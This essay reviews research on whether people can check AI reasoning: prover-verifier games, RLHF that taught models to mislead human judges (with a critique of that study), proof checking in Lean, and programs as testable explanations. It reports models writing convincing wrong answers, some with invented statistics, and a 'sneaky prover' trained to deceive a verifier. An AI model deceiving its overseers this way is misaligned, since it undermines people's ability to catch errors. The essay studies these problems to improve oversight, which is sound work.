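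In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to solve grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, and the solutions eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right.

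More capable models don't necessarily write less helpful reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two much weaker models the opening of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they could solve the problem. They report a correlation of −0.39 between the stronger models' accuracy and how much their text helped. But the rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, and Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the most accurate, wrote the most helpful text. The two readers were small language models, which may benefit from long, repetitive text that would exhaust a person.

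One solution is to let the model reason in whatever text works best and give people a summary. Bhambri and colleagues recommend separating the two, and their participants found the summaries much easier to read. But a summary can leave out the step that would have worried an auditor, or turn rambling text that had no effect on the answer into a tidy argument that looks as if it did. So auditors should keep the original text and run their interventions on it.

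### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the first model can improve its score by writing wrong answers that people are more likely to approve.

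This seems to have happened in an experiment reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' work, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows how often the judges accepted wrong work.

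| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions | Predicted approval of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preference between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly any more accurate, but false acceptances rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. The judges worked at least as long as before, using the full three minutes on the story questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first one.

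Later work casts doubt on how much of this came from ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the experiment. The model that scored answers to the story questions never received the stories. The model in training received extracts too short for it to work out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. On those questions it could only guess and give convincing-sounding answers, and the scoring model had no way to penalise it for being wrong.

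Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on chatbot preferences with the full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the scores increased. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but still did not fall as the scores increased. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not explain everything about the original result.

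They reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study, so the original finding that people accepted more wrong answers from those particular models still stands. But that finding doesn't establish how often normal training produces such models. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Zhu and colleagues' post-training results also fit this concern, because wrong answers that readers had at first rejected became more convincing, though those readers were language models.

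### Training for checkability

If training on approval can make errors harder to see, training on a different goal might make them easier to see. Kirchner and colleagues tried this with a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether a solution is correct. A larger one, the prover, plays two roles:

- As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
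- As the sneaky prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the sneaky ones. The verifier should therefore get better at catching subtle mistakes, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can tell apart from the sneaky ones.

The contractors with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. The method therefore prevented most of the loss in clarity that training for correctness alone had caused. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed.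 The method also leaves the developer with a model that can write misleading solutions on request.

Making solutions easier to check also lowered accuracy, an effect the researchers call the legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports these figures and tries to avoid the loss by splitting the work between two models. The solver solves the problem, and the translator rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and its reward falls if it makes a wrong answer unusually convincing. On grade-school maths, the solver was right 57.0% of the time alone and 56.9% with the translator. A version of the original game scored 22.3% in the same test.

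Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They also call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker requirement than matching the solver's reasoning. A reader could use a good translation to check that the answer is right, but not to find out how the solver got it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tried to make a model's reasoning text both checkable and relevant to its answer. They measured relevance by cutting the text short at successive points and recording how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. They measured checkability by testing whether another model, GPT-4o-mini, reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. When they trained a model only to answer correctly, relevance fell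 on 19 of 40 tasks and checkability on 17. When they also rewarded relevance and checkability, both improved with little or no loss of accuracy.

This is promising because it addresses faithfulness as well as readability. But the measure of checkability is lenient, since GPT-4o-mini can reach the same answer even when several steps are missing, and again no people took part. Of the three methods, only the 2024 method has evidence that people can check the results more easily.

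Success in such a test also doesn't guarantee safety against a model that tries to deceive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes between an average error over a set of tasks and a limit on false acceptance that holds for every strategy a model might use. The contractors' results are an average over the solutions they saw, so a model with a new way to mislead them could succeed much more often.

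### More than anyone can read

Suppose a hospital's model writes 10,000 explanations a month, and an auditor needs three minutes to read each one:

10,000 × 3 minutes = 30,000 minutes = 500 hours

That is twelve and a half 40-hour weeks, so the hospital would need about three full-time auditors to keep up. Having two people read each explanation would double that number.

Reading a random sample instead works badly for rare faults. If ten of the 10,000 explanations reveal a serious fault, the auditor has to read about 2,600, which takes 130 hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. An auditor who would recognise the fault only half the time has to read about 5,200, which takes 260 hours, to have the same chance of noticing it.

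Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, makes a similar argument about scientific papers. A community can check its work only as long as

cost of checking one item × number of items ≤ total capacity for checking

AI has made plausible papers much easier to produce without making them much easier to check. Ma also points out that every new reader has to reconstruct the argument, and suggests that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions so that people can check one piece at a time. Ma offers an argument and a prototype but does not measure how much time the maps would save.

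The problem is worse when the material is difficult, as with AI-written mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, which is only a guess, one person would need about 14 years to check them all. Unlike the hospital, OpenAI couldn't solve this by hiring more auditors, because few people can follow some of these proofs.

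### Proofs that nobody has understood

Mathematicians can hand much of this work to a computer. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof precisely enough for software to check every step. In *Lean*, its chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains that the software that has to be trustworthy is small and that other programs can check an exported proof independently. In one of his examples, the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon had ChatGPT write the Lean proof for a problem with a $1,000 prize. A reader can know that such a proof is valid without following it or finding it plausible.

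According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the OpenAI papers came with proof code that a computer can check. People would have to check the remaining 400 or so by reading them.

For the others, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. According to the newsletter The AI Architect, Lean guarantees that the proof follows from the statement it was given, but not that the statement faithfully represents the open problem. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. It will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. The proof would be valid, but someone who meant ordinary subtraction would not have proved the claim they intended.

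This check is especially important when an AI system also writes the formal statement. Axiom's AxiomProver translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it, while a separate checker verifies each step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). If AxiomProver mistranslated the problem, the checker would still approve a valid proof of the mistranslation.

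Even so, checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. A statement and its definitions might fill a page or two, while the proof runs to thousands of lines. The readers need to be experts in the subject, but they can spend their time on the statement and definitions, which only people can judge.

Computer-checked proofs also work for some programs, but not for most explanations in this field. Nobody can write a formal statement of "this patient will develop sepsis" and prove it from her chart. A computer-checked proof also doesn't show how the model found it, so it can't help an auditor looking for a hidden objective.

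### What checkable explanations cost

Where a proof isn't possible, people can ask a model for an explanation that a computer can at least test. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after an unstated rule has changed them, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash either give the new grid directly or write a program that carries out the rule, which they could check by running it on the worked examples.

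The model solved 93 of the 120 puzzles without programs and 68 with the best method that required one. Requiring a program may reduce the score by somewhat less than this difference, because the method without programs used more calls to the model. The comparison also covers only one model, and the requirement might affect a stronger one less.

The programs had some advantages. Seven puzzles were solved only by methods that wrote programs in the researchers' restricted programming language, though 28 were solved only by direct answers. The search can also stop once a program passes on the worked examples, which saved up to 49% of the permitted calls. Direct answers don't allow this because they can't be tested until someone reveals the solution.

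But a program could pass the test without having found the right rule. For 106 puzzles, the model produced a program that reproduced all the worked examples, yet at least 38 of those puzzles remained unsolved. If every yellow shape in the examples is also a cross, for instance, a program that recolours all yellow shapes will pass, even if the intended rule applies only to crosses. The researchers trained a classifier to pick the better programs, but it made almost no difference to the best-performing method. They didn't test whether people who read the programs could have done better.
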